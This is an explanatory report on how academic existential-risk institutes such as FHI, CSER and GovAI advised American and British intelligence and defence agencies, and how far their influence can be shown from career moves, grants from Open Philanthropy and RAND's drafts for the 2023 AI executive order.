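# How academic existential-risk institutes advise intelligence and defence agencies, and what the advice has produced

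## The institutes, the agencies and how advice passes between them

Existential-risk institutes are university research centres that study events that could kill a large share of humanity, or all of it. The best known developed at Oxford and Cambridge after 2005. Their researchers wrote about engineered pandemics, nuclear war, artificial intelligence (AI) and other dangers with few or no precedents. Some of them have also advised intelligence and defence agencies, chiefly in the United States and Britain. Much of this advice was given in private, so it is easier to show that a meeting took place than that it changed what anyone did.

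### Two kinds of risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, for example if people survive but can never rebuild what they had. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity would recover.

Researchers have not settled how much harm makes an event a global catastrophe. Baum (2009), in a review of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives its editors' threshold as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, a submission to a House of Lords inquiry into risk planning, also mention a far higher threshold, the loss of a tenth of the human population. They count the Black Death as a global catastrophe, but it was not an existential one because the societies it struck eventually recovered.

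American law defines existential risk more narrowly than Oxford philosophers do. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress limited the term to outcomes "that would result in human extinction", as Pielke notes in *Global Existential Risks*. The assessment Congress ordered, by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), uses "global catastrophic risk" for anything that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. A permanent collapse that left some people alive would therefore be catastrophic under the American definitions, but not existential as it would be under the Oxford one.

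### The institutes and their neighbours

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, for an initial term of three years, with money from the technology writer James Martin. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the fullest history, though Sandberg, a long-serving researcher there, warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. In its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides its director and worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement, which the European Union funded. The emphasis changed around 2010. A chapter on AI in a book Bostrom was writing grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about machines more capable than people.

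Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, then gave FHI larger grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. At its peak the institute had about 40 staff, including a biosafety team that regularly dealt with policymakers and law enforcement. Meanwhile, its relations with the university worsened. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

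The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in November 2012. They announced it before it had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. Tallinn made the founding donation. The University of Cambridge, in *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, describes the centre's aim as steering a small part of the university's intellectual resources and reputation towards handling new technology safely. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the founding executive director, and Sandberg calls the two centres siblings. CSER has outlived FHI and is now one of three centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in November 2023.

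The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside FHI. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, came to Oxford in 2017 to start a programme on how governments and companies should manage AI. The programme took its present name in 2018 and grew into FHI's largest team. In 2021 it left the university to become an independent non-profit, keeping its subject and many of its people. Sandberg attributes the departure to the faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. Dafoe was also taking a senior post at the AI company DeepMind, which Oxford would not let him combine with his university position. GovAI now says its central focus is the threats that general-purpose AI may pose to security, which brings its research close to the agencies' work.

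The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University in Washington, studies what new technologies mean for national security. Existential risk is not its stated purpose, though it is easy to mistake for an existential-risk institute. Open Philanthropy, FHI's most important funder, also paid for CSET's launch, and former GovAI researchers have gone to work there.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a London think tank independent of any university. It offers the British government "extra hands" on extreme risks and counts the academic study of existential risk among its inspirations. Its two heads in 2021, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, were both research affiliates of CSER, and both had worked in government, Mercer in the international development department and Dannreuther in the Cabinet Office. These overlaps make it hard to assign credit when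 CLTR persuades a ministry of something, because the idea may have come from Cambridge or Oxford even though policy specialists did the persuading.

### The agencies

On the American side, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collects intelligence abroad, analyses it for the president and other senior officials, and carries out covert action. The National Intelligence Council combines the judgements of US intelligence agencies into joint assessments, some of which look years ahead. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds outside research for those agencies and does no spying itself.

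In Britain, the Ministry of Defence runs the armed forces and the nuclear deterrent and has its own intelligence branch. Much of its science comes from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, includes the National Security Secretariat and the Joint Intelligence Organisation. The Secretariat coordinates policy for the National Security Council, runs the government's crisis-response system and oversees readiness for chemical, biological and radiological dangers. The Joint Intelligence Organisation writes assessments for ministers. Its analysts draw on think tanks and academia as well as secret reporting, and they cover emerging technology and health security alongside traditional threats, according to the College for National Security's *Guide to the UK National Security Community* (2025).

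### What each side wants

Agencies know how to assess recurring dangers such as floods and terrorist attacks, which happen often enough for officials to estimate the next one from past events. An engineered pandemic has no such record. Avin and colleagues argue that extreme risks are hard for governments to judge because they are complex and lack precedent.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, sent the same Lords inquiry a critique of the British government's National Security Risk Assessment by two CSER affiliates, Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon. Ord reports in *Three lines of defence* that they found officials had left out low-probability and emerging risks, relied too heavily on recent events and could have made more use of outside experts. The last National Risk Register before Covid-19 had put the toll from emerging infectious diseases at up to 100 deaths, and the national plan for pandemic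 influenza had no provision for a lockdown.

The people who identified this problem were also offering the solution, which is a reason for some caution. In the University of Cambridge's *Governments are failing to understand global catastrophic risks*, Des Browne, a former defence secretary, agreed with them that national governments struggle to understand such risks. He also had an interest, as vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a charity with which CSER researchers had worked. But the figure of 100 deaths came from the government's own register, so it does not depend on their motives.

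The institutes wanted to affect policy from early on. Sandberg recalls that the Oxford school which first funded FHI expected researchers to answer the "so what?" question of how their work could change the world. British universities also have a financial reason to ask it. The Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment that guides the distribution of public research money, has scored the effects of research outside academia since 2014, and in 2021 those effects made up a quarter of a university's result. For that round the University of Cambridge submitted *Existential Risk*, a case study of CSER's influence on policy, supported by testimonials and citations in official reports. Because such case studies are bids for credit, their writers have every reason to describe influence at its strongest.

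Whether advising is worthwhile is less clear for an individual researcher. In *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, a guide for CSER staff, Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes list contacts, reputation, consultancy fees and future jobs among the rewards. The drawbacks they list are time away from research, advice that officials never use, and application forms for academic posts that cover publications but not policy work. In their interviews, they asked colleagues whether confidential work, which a researcher cannot publish, had held back their academic standing.

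### How advice travels

Six channels carry most of the advice, and they differ a good deal in what they leave for outsiders to find.

| Channel | What happens | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Private consultation | Officials invite a researcher to a meeting or workshop | Little beyond a mention by the institute |
| Movement of staff | A researcher takes a government job, or an official joins an institute | The career, but not the advice |
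| Commissioned research | An agency pays for a study or a longer programme | Contracts and papers, unless they are secret |
| Evidence to public inquiries | Researchers answer a call from a parliamentary committee or a department | Often the full text |
| Secondment | A researcher works in government for a fixed period, then returns | Sometimes a name and a department |
| Exercise | Officials play through a crisis that researchers have designed | Perhaps the scenario, seldom what the players concluded |

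Rios Rojas and colleagues explain how a private consultation with the Cabinet Office works. It begins with an invitation, a proposal or a personal contact. They suggest working with a go-between such as Alpenglow (now CLTR), which can make introductions and train the researcher. The researcher settles the agenda and expectations beforehand, brings evidence-backed recommendations, and sticks to a script. They also suggest asking afterwards for the "action notes", which list the steps officials took away from the meeting. CSER staff contributed to a Cabinet Office assessment of emerging threats in this way.

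*Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021) was CSER's response to an open Cabinet Office consultation on Britain's resilience strategy. Anyone may reply to such a consultation, so a long list of submissions is evidence of effort more than of access. Secondments give much closer access but leave a thinner record. Sandberg mentions that several junior FHI researchers went into government to advise on technology policy, but he does not name them or their departments. A body such as IARPA, for which FHI did some work, can also commission research. The institutes also design exercises. In September 2019, Shahar Avin of CSER led a design session at FHI that produced *Intelligence Rising*, a game about possible futures for AI.

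One channel often opens another. Rios Rojas and colleagues advise researchers to start small, because a job done well can lead to larger ones.

### What officials ask

Many of the questions concern how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. That total includes one in ten for AI whose aims conflict with those of people, one in thirty for engineered pandemics, one in a thousand for nuclear war and one in ten thousand for all natural hazards together. He calls these rough personal estimates and expects other experts to differ. No one can check them against a past frequency of human extinction. Rios Rojas and colleagues tell researchers to state plainly when a number is an estimate, so that officials do not mistake it for the result of a quantitative analysis.

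Officials also need to know which research is dual-use, meaning that its results can be used for both good and harm. A technique that helps a laboratory build a virus to test a vaccine may also help someone else build a weapon. One of Ord's proposals is to screen DNA synthesis for dangerous pathogens. Advice that lists the most dangerous experiments in detail would also be useful to an attacker. Researchers call this an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information.

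Ord wanted the Ministry of Defence to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communication systems, and to press other countries to do the same.

To prepare government for disasters that may not happen in any minister's lifetime, Ord proposed three lines of defence, a structure he took from industry. Eight small units inside departments would manage particular risks, a deputy national security adviser would hold those departments to account, and an independent institute outside government would audit the whole arrangement. He put the cost at £8.26 million a year and said philanthropists might pay part of it. He also said about 20 experts had expressed interest in working in the new bodies. Advice about how to organise government can therefore also be a proposal to employ the adviser's colleagues. This does not make the advice wrong, but it gives officials a reason to seek a second opinion.

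### Contact, trace and effect

A claim that an institute influenced an agency can rest on three levels of proof. Contact means that researchers gave advice. Trace means that the advice appears in an official text. Effect means that the advice changed a decision.

In an invented example, a researcher tells the National Security Secretariat in March that Britain should keep a register of every laboratory that stores a certain family of viruses. An invitation or a set of minutes would prove that the two were in contact. Eighteen months later, the government publishes a biosecurity strategy that promises such a register. If the strategy cites the researcher's paper or repeats an unusual phrase from it, that would be a trace of the advice. Otherwise, the promise could have come from elsewhere. A scientific academy may have asked for the same register, or officials may have drafted the promise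 in February and consulted the researcher to get outside support for it.

Showing that the advice had an effect requires knowing something about what the government would have done without the meeting. Useful evidence would include an earlier draft with no register in it, or testimony from an official who had opposed the idea, changed her mind after the conversation and has no stake in the institute's reputation. The effect might also be partial, if the register was coming anyway and the advice brought it forward by two years. A department can also publish a commitment to a register and never fund it, so the commitment alone doesn't show that the register exists.

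Advice can also have an effect without leaving a trace. Suppose the secretariat had planned to publish the laboratories' addresses but dropped the plan after the researcher pointed out that thieves could use them. No official text would record the change. Rios Rojas and colleagues accept that some conversations have no traceable outcome, and they urge researchers to consider what would have happened without the engagement. In this example, only the officials in the room could answer that, and secrecy rules might stop them.

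## What the institutes report about their own advisory work

FHI and its researchers say they advised three American intelligence bodies: IARPA, the CIA and the National Intelligence Council. Each claim is a sentence or less in a news item or a biography. They were in a position to know, so the claims are good evidence that some contact took place. But the claims don't include most of what a reader would need to judge whether the advice mattered.

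### IARPA, the CIA and the National Intelligence Council

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) made the most specific claim in a short news item, *US IARPA Director Jason Matheny visits*, where it said it had been advising IARPA on existential risk "for some time". During the visit, Matheny, who had been a research associate at FHI in 2009 and 2010, met researchers to discuss biosecurity, AI safety and policies for reducing existential risk, "among other topics".

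The item is undated. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, announced Matheny's appointment as director on 3 August 2015 (ODNI, 2015), so the visit came after that. The item's place among FHI's other posts suggests late 2016.

"For some time" implies more than one conversation, and FHI said explicitly that the subject was existential risk. It did not say who gave the advice, what IARPA asked, whether there was a fee or whether any of the advice was written. It is also unclear whether the earlier advice covered the same topics as the visit. Because IARPA funds research, FHI may have suggested projects or commented on proposals, or it may have discussed existential risk in general without trying to inform a particular decision.

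The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* supports the claim and extends it to defence. FHI reported "consultations" with seven named bodies, including IARPA, the US Department of Defense and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military. FHI wrote both accounts, so the review does not independently confirm the claim, but it does make it less likely that the news item was just loosely worded.

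The claim about the CIA is older. According to his speaker's biography for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* in July 2008, Bostrom had worked "briefly" as an expert consultant for the European Commission and for the CIA in Washington. He may have done this work before he founded the institute in 2005. The subject of his work for the CIA is unknown and may not have been extinction, since he was then also writing about human enhancement, nanotechnology and the foundations of probability.

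Later biographies of Bostrom are vaguer about his consulting. *Nick Bostrom*, a Metanexus web profile from when he had more than 140 publications, describes him as an occasional consultant to "various governmental agencies" in Britain, Europe and the United States. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae*, which he updated after FHI closed, mentions no consultancy in its short biography or list of positions. The omission means little, because people often drop brief jobs from their biographies as their careers lengthen.

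The evidence for Ord's link to the National Intelligence Council also comes from biographies. Edge, a website for essays by scientists and philosophers, lists the council among the bodies he has advised, along with the World Health Organization (WHO), the World Bank, the World Economic Forum and three parts of the British government. *Toby Ord*, a page on the website of his publisher, Hachette Book Group, has a similar list. Both lists are probably based on the same text supplied by Ord, so they count as one source.

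A later profile, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Dr Toby Ord*, omits the council, along with the World Bank, the World Economic Forum and the Cabinet Office, and adds the United Nations and the OECD. This looks like routine editing for a new job and a different audience. The omission is no reason to think that Ord withdrew the claim.

| Agency | Adviser | When | Subject | Fee or written product |
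|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARPA | FHI staff, unnamed | "For some time" before a visit in about 2016 | Existential risk | Not stated |
| US Department of Defense and DARPA | FHI staff, unnamed | In or before 2016 | Not stated | Not stated |
| CIA | Nick Bostrom | Before July 2008 | Not stated | Not stated |
| National Intelligence Council | Toby Ord | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### Talks to defence and security audiences

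The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) kept better records of its speaking engagements. Its *Talks* is a long list that includes several talks to defence and security audiences, most with exact dates. In June 2009 an FHI speaker gave a keynote on global catastrophic risks at a private event in Virginia for Booz Allen, a consulting firm that does much of its business with American defence and intelligence agencies. A year later an FHI speaker gave a presentation on cyber-security for the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and the Oxford Martin School.

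Two talks in 2012 had closer links to intelligence agencies. One, in Washington, was for the Global Futures Forum, a network in which intelligence agencies from several countries meet outside experts. The other was for a Biometrics Working Group, listed with a web address that belonged to CESG, then the information-security arm of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. In November 2013 someone from FHI spoke about ethics at a planning meeting of the US Army's research laboratories.

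Of these, only the Booz Allen talk was about global catastrophic risk. The Washington talk covered cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs or devices that improve memory or concentration, and the talk for the biometrics group covered biometrics and "future transparency". FHI had specialists in such subjects, and armies and security services have practical reasons to be interested in them. Counting every meeting between FHI and a security body as advice on human extinction would therefore give far too high a total. A talk is also weaker evidence of advice than a consultation, since the audience may not have a question it needs answered.

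The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Quarterly Update (July 2017)* (2017) reports that Bostrom was advising "some key actors in AI policy", but does not name them. That quarter, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, took part in a workshop on AI and nuclear security at RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the US military. Sandberg spoke about AI at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which works mainly for the American armed forces.

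### What FHI left out of its fuller accounts

FHI and its university could have described these ties in full in two longer documents. One is *AI*, the case study of FHI's influence that the University of Oxford entered for the 2021 research assessment. It covers 2014 to 2020, a period that includes the IARPA visit and the consultations with the Department of Defense. Oxford claimed influence on three groups in the British Parliament, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI, the Bank of England and philanthropic funders, but not on any intelligence or defence agency. The "World Intelligence Congress" mentioned in the case study is a Chinese event about AI, not spying.

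The rules of the exercise partly explain the omission. The form allowed about 750 words to describe the influence and about ten sources to corroborate it. Oxford could cite numbered paragraphs in published reports for its parliamentary claims, but it could corroborate a private consultation only if an official agreed to write a testimonial. The case study also covered only AI, so advice to IARPA on biosecurity would not have belonged in it.

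In his final report on FHI, Sandberg names eight staff who were invited to speak to the British Parliament. He also mentions Bostrom's appearance at the United Nations in 2015, Ord's advice to the UN Secretary-General's office, his own advice to a National Geographic television series, and Dafoe's presentation to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. The subcommittee is a group of legislators and runs no armed forces. The report is more than 90 pages long, but Sandberg does not mention advice to IARPA, the CIA, the National Intelligence Council or any defence ministry. He describes Matheny as a former FHI member who "began forecasting tournaments", contests in which people give probabilities for future events and organisers score them afterwards. He does not mention in that passage that Matheny ran IARPA or that FHI advised it.

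Sandberg, who wrote the institute's longest history, evidently did not regard advice to intelligence agencies as one of the institute's main achievements. But the omission does not show that the earlier claims were false, because he wrote from his own perspective and most of the report is about research.

### Statements from CSER and GovAI

CSER's staff guide disclosed the centre's contribution to the Cabinet Office's assessment of emerging threats.

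CSER's contact with Matheny was through a public lecture on AI and American national security, which CSER (2019) announced for 1 October 2019 at Trinity College, Cambridge. By then he had left IARPA and was running CSET at Georgetown. The lecture does not count as advice from CSER to an agency, because a former official was informing academics.

GovAI's annual report for 2025 refers to "government bodies crafting public policy". The phrase could include a defence ministry, but it does not establish that one was involved. GovAI also reports that people from its training programmes went on to the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. These career moves do not show what advice GovAI itself gave.

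### Why the record is thin

Confidentiality is part of the explanation, because an agency's questions reveal what worries it and consultants often have to promise silence. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) also had its own reasons to withhold material. In mid-2016, according to FHI, Sandberg and an intern drafted a protocol for managing information hazards in universities. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, was meanwhile preparing internal documents on the safe development of advanced AI and on possible ways to reduce existential risk and keep relations between powerful states stable. FHI did not say whether anyone in government received them.

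But secrecy cannot explain everything, because the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had itself published the agencies' names. It had also described private work without disclosing the content. In an update for early 2017, it reported in one sentence that Piers Millett, its biosecurity specialist, had given the WHO an internal briefing on which pathogens to prioritise. Work for the Finnish government was documented more fully. Researchers reviewed more than a hundred ways to reduce existential risk, picked three that seemed within easy reach, and published the result.

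The contact may have been slight. FHI had about 24 people in 2016, counting associates and support staff, and its review for that year named dozens of organisations it had dealt with, from the Bank of England to Audi, without showing how much contact it had with each. FHI's updates for mid-2016, early 2017 and mid-2017 record talks, visits and even the arrival of interns, but no advice to an intelligence agency. Matheny's history with FHI also makes informal advice more likely. He could have asked former colleagues for an opinion without a contract, and neither side would have had much reason to write it down.

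Neither biographies nor the research assessment rewards a careful account of what an agency asked and what it did with the answer. A prestigious name strengthens a biography even when the details are left out. In the research assessment, a university earns credit for influence it can corroborate, so it has good reason to cite a parliamentary report rather than a private meeting.

Slight contact seems the most likely reason the final report doesn't mention the CIA or the National Intelligence Council. Bostrom's own conference described his work as brief, and the claim in each case is only a name in a list. IARPA's omission is harder to explain, because FHI's wording suggests a lasting relationship and the subject was central to its mission. The advice may have passed between a few people who did not include Sandberg, or it may have seemed too informal to record.

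Contracts or official correspondence could settle some of this. An invoice would show that an agency paid, and a statement of work would show what it asked. Neither FHI's reports nor the biographies cite any such document. Oxford and Cambridge are subject to Britain's Freedom of Information Act, so anyone can ask them for their agreements with an agency, although the Act has exemptions for national security and for confidential information from foreign governments. If a tie was informal, there may be no contract to release.

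### From contact to effect

Institutes are a good source on which agencies they have met, because their researchers attended the meetings and an institute would be embarrassed if an agency it named as a client denied it. They know much less about what happened afterwards. An official may thank a researcher warmly and then stick to a decision she had already made, or she may be persuaded but fail to convince her colleagues. The researcher is unlikely to hear about it in either case.

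FHI's one claim of success with an agency illustrates the problem. Its staff worked out "top funding ideas" for improving the long-term future and presented them to a large foundation, several major donors and "a government agency". In its review for 2016, FHI reported that some of the ideas had "already been adopted", but did not identify the agency, the ideas or who had adopted them. The agency could have been IARPA, which funds research, or Britain's Department for International Development, where Ord was then meeting senior officials to discuss their priorities. It's also possible that only the private donors adopted any of the ideas.

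Self-reports can also be wrong about simple facts. FHI put its evidence to a House of Commons inquiry on AI in April and May 2016, while Oxford's case study dates the testimony to 24 March. Parliament publishes its evidence, so readers can check which date is right, but outsiders cannot check an account of a private conversation with IARPA.

The best evidence of effect in the Oxford case study came from Open Philanthropy's account of its own decisions. It told the university in October 2020 that Bostrom's work had directly informed them, and its chief executive had already said that *Superintelligence* had helped convince him that AI risk was important. This is much stronger evidence than an adviser's own impression, though Open Philanthropy was also FHI's most important funder and had some interest in defending that choice. Comparable evidence for IARPA would be a statement from an official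 who ran a research programme and could describe what it would have looked like without FHI's advice. Matheny might be able to give one, but as a former FHI associate he would not be neutral.

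## Careers and grants that connect the institutes to government

Jason Matheny is the best-documented link between an existential-risk institute and the American intelligence agencies. He was a research associate at FHI before he joined IARPA, which he later ran. He then ran CSET, led technology and security policy at the White House, and has run RAND since 2022. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that became FHI's most important funder, also gave millions to CSET and RAND.

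Jobs and grants leave better records than private conversations do. Since 2023, journalists and members of Congress have used those records to argue that a small group of people with one main donor has too much say over American AI policy. The records show that people from this group reached senior posts, but they are much weaker evidence of who shaped those people's conclusions.

### Jason Matheny's career

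Matheny was working on HIV prevention in India in 2002 when scientists announced that they had made the polio virus in a test tube. According to RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), a profile of its new president, he feared that someone would soon be able to rebuild smallpox in the same way. He emailed Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small office for long-range strategy. Marshall agreed to meet him, and that was Matheny's introduction to national security. FHI opened in 2005, so he probably knew someone in the Pentagon before he knew anyone at FHI.

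Accounts of Jason Matheny's time at Oxford differ. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) gave the most specific one in its notice of his later visit, which called him a research associate from 2009 to 2010. Two official biographies, RAND's *Jason Matheny* and CSET's *Jason Matheny*, list "Oxford University" among his earlier employers, alongside the World Bank and Princeton, but give no title or dates. Both versions can be true, since FHI was part of Oxford. The post may not have been full-time. FHI had few salaried posts in its early years, and Sandberg gives the same title to Robin Hanson, an economist whose professorship was in the United States.

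Matheny began at IARPA as a programme manager, designing research programmes and choosing outside teams to carry them out. His first subject was the detection of biological weapons. He later headed a division called the Office of Anticipating Surprise and oversaw an experiment in which tens of thousands of ordinary people forecast world events. He became IARPA's director in August 2015 and an assistant director of national intelligence a few years later. He also co-led the plan for AI research that the White House released in 2016, and in 2018 Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

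After IARPA he founded CSET, which opened at Georgetown in 2019. He worked at the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. Fox News lists three posts there: deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, coordinator for the same subjects at the National Security Council, and deputy director for national security in the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

RAND (2022) announced on 7 June 2022 that its trustees had chosen Matheny from more than 200 candidates to become president on 5 July. In the profile that followed, he said he hoped people would remember him for "reducing the risk of human extinction by .00000001 percent or greater". He was still president in May 2026, when RAND (2026) quoted him on the appointment of a new head for its national security division.

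In March 2026, RAND's division for global and emerging risks included a centre on AI and security, a forecasting initiative, and a centre on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental work), according to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026). FHI had studied similar subjects with a far smaller staff than RAND, which has nearly 2,000 people and long-standing government clients.

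Matheny worked on existential risk and later held posts with the money and staff to act on it, but this does not show that FHI gave him his concerns or helped him get the jobs. He was worried about engineered viruses before he came to Oxford, and his affiliation with FHI was short. He became IARPA's director under Barack Obama and kept the post under Donald Trump, so his rise did not depend on one party.

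### Other moves in both directions

Des Browne was Britain's defence secretary from 2006 to 2008. CSER was founded in 2012, so he dealt with its researchers only after he had left the ministry. A former minister can explain to academics how a defence department makes decisions. He can also endorse their findings, as Browne did when he backed the Cambridge criticism of government risk planning, but he can't instruct officials to act on them.

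Secondments take researchers closer to decisions. According to Sandberg, junior FHI researchers were seconded to government in the institute's final years, after the pandemic had made officials more interested in global risks. They worked on technology policy, which could mean AI, biotechnology or something else. Without their names or departments, outsiders cannot link them to a particular document.

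GovAI's link with the British government is easier to trace through individuals. Jade Leung was in the first GovAI team at FHI in 2017. She later worked at OpenAI, and then became chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Her career connects the institute to a leading AI company as well as to GovAI, so her views on testing could have come from GovAI, OpenAI or neither.

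### Open Philanthropy's grants

Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, after making the grants described here.

Open Philanthropy has links to effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces the movement to 2009, when Ord and another Oxford philosopher, William MacAskill, started a pledge to give at least a tenth of one's income to the most effective charities. Many early supporters gave to causes such as malaria prevention. Some later decided that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority, and donors in the movement began funding AI safety work.

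Sandberg says the donation behind the foundation's second grant to FHI, in 2018, was the largest that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had received. Much of the money went unspent because the faculty had too few administrators to handle hiring and later froze hiring.

The grants also came too late to explain Bostrom's work for the CIA or FHI's first advice to IARPA. According to Sandberg's figures, FHI received 60% of its funding between 2005 and 2016 from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors.

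CSET depended far more heavily on Open Philanthropy. A $55 million grant launched the centre in 2019. By 2021 Open Philanthropy's grants totalled $97 million, almost all of CSET's funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in a letter to Matheny that RAND received $16 million from the foundation in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a hostile Daily Beast article from March 2024, put the total at $25 million. Neither source shows how its figure was calculated, and the larger one may include grants that Cruz left out.

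| Recipient | Open Philanthropy's grants | Years | Weight in the recipient's finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | £1.6 million and £13.3 million | 2017 and 2018 | Most important funder in its later years |
| CSET | $97 million | 2019 to 2021 | Almost all its funding |
| RAND | $16 million, or $25 million by another count | 2023, or up to March 2024 | $16 million is less than 5% of one year's revenue |

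Schneider's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future* gives RAND's 2023 revenue as more than $350 million. Losing Open Philanthropy's funding would have hurt some of RAND's AI and biosecurity researchers but not threatened the organisation, whereas CSET could hardly have survived the loss in its first years. Concerns about dependence on a donor therefore apply much more to CSET than to RAND.

### Fellows and borrowed staff

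The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets US federal agencies borrow employees from universities and some non-profits for a limited period. The lender usually keeps paying their salaries. The government sometimes reimburses the lender, and otherwise the lender or its donors bear the cost.

While at the White House, Matheny used the act to bring in Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on AI and cyber-security, to help write the administration's AI policy. According to paperwork the Washington Examiner obtained through a freedom of information request, Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan and the federal government repaid the university each month, so taxpayers rather than Open Philanthropy paid for his White House work. But the appointment shows how good CSET's access was, because Matheny had founded the centre.

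The newspaper presented the arrangement as a possible conflict of interest, partly because Moskovitz also had a financial stake in AI policy. He was a major investor in the first funding round of the AI company Anthropic in early 2021, around when Matheny and Buchanan entered government. In 2025 he moved his shares, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

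Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same act to hire AI experts. The newspaper accepted that his ties to CSET did not mean the centre or its donors had dictated his opinions.

Open Philanthropy also supports the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with AI expertise in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND. Cruz noted that Matheny sat on Horizon's board. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, a critic said the fellows had a conflict of interest when they worked on policies that matter to their funder. Horizon replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it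 did not screen applicants for ideology. That is a fair answer to the charge that Horizon gives its fellows orders, but their views may still be unrepresentative because people who already worry about AI may be more likely to apply.

Some fellows worked inside government, which is a much closer connection to the security agencies than a grant to a university. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, Cruz cited a March 2024 report that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows who worked on AI at the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the National Security Council. Cruz did not name the fellows or say which decisions they had worked on.

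RAND has its own fellowship in technology and security policy. Matheny told Schneider that fellows could choose how to spend about 80% of their time and would spend the rest on analysis for policymakers. He said this analysis might bring them into contact with an assistant secretary of defence.

### Access and control

A shared donor and a former colleague in the right office can get a researcher into a meeting, and can also affect which subjects researchers study. Matheny told Schneider that when a client pays RAND for research, the client owns the question but "We own the results." He said that RAND persuades clients to accept a better version of the question perhaps a third of the time, and that foundation money helped it do more open-ended work.

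Matheny was describing his own organisation, so he had an interest in making it sound independent. Even if RAND works as he said, a donor can still influence what it studies. A grant for research on the risks of advanced AI leaves RAND free to conclude that the risks are small, but it also means that more people there work on looking for such risks.

Proving control would require more direct evidence, such as a grant agreement that let Open Philanthropy approve reports, a draft that a donor had altered, or testimony from a researcher whose managers had suppressed an unwelcome result. Neither Cruz nor the Washington Examiner pointed to such evidence.

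A donor may not need that sort of control. As the Washington Examiner observed, donors often choose people who already agree with them, and those people can reach conclusions the donor likes without pressure. Matheny quoted the saying "personnel is policy" to Schneider when discussing how to build a good research team, but his critics make much the same point as a complaint about government. They are right that selection matters, but choosing like-minded people is different from dictating results, and the remedy is to appoint people with a wider range of views.

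### RAND and the 2023 executive order

The most serious claim about this network concerns Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4 directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for measurement and technical standards, to develop safety standards for AI. It also required companies to give the government information about the training and safety testing of their most powerful general-purpose models.

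In December 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that a senior information scientist and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for the order. According to the account Cruz later relayed to Matheny, they had been particularly involved in the fourth section. Bordelon also described RAND's financial links to Open Philanthropy and reported that the foundation was funding Horizon's placements in agencies and think tanks.

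Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny said that RAND had helped the White House with it. A RAND spokesperson told Politico that the organisation had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. A spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements are compatible if Matheny's staff did the work and he did not, but RAND and Politico still disagree over how much RAND wrote.

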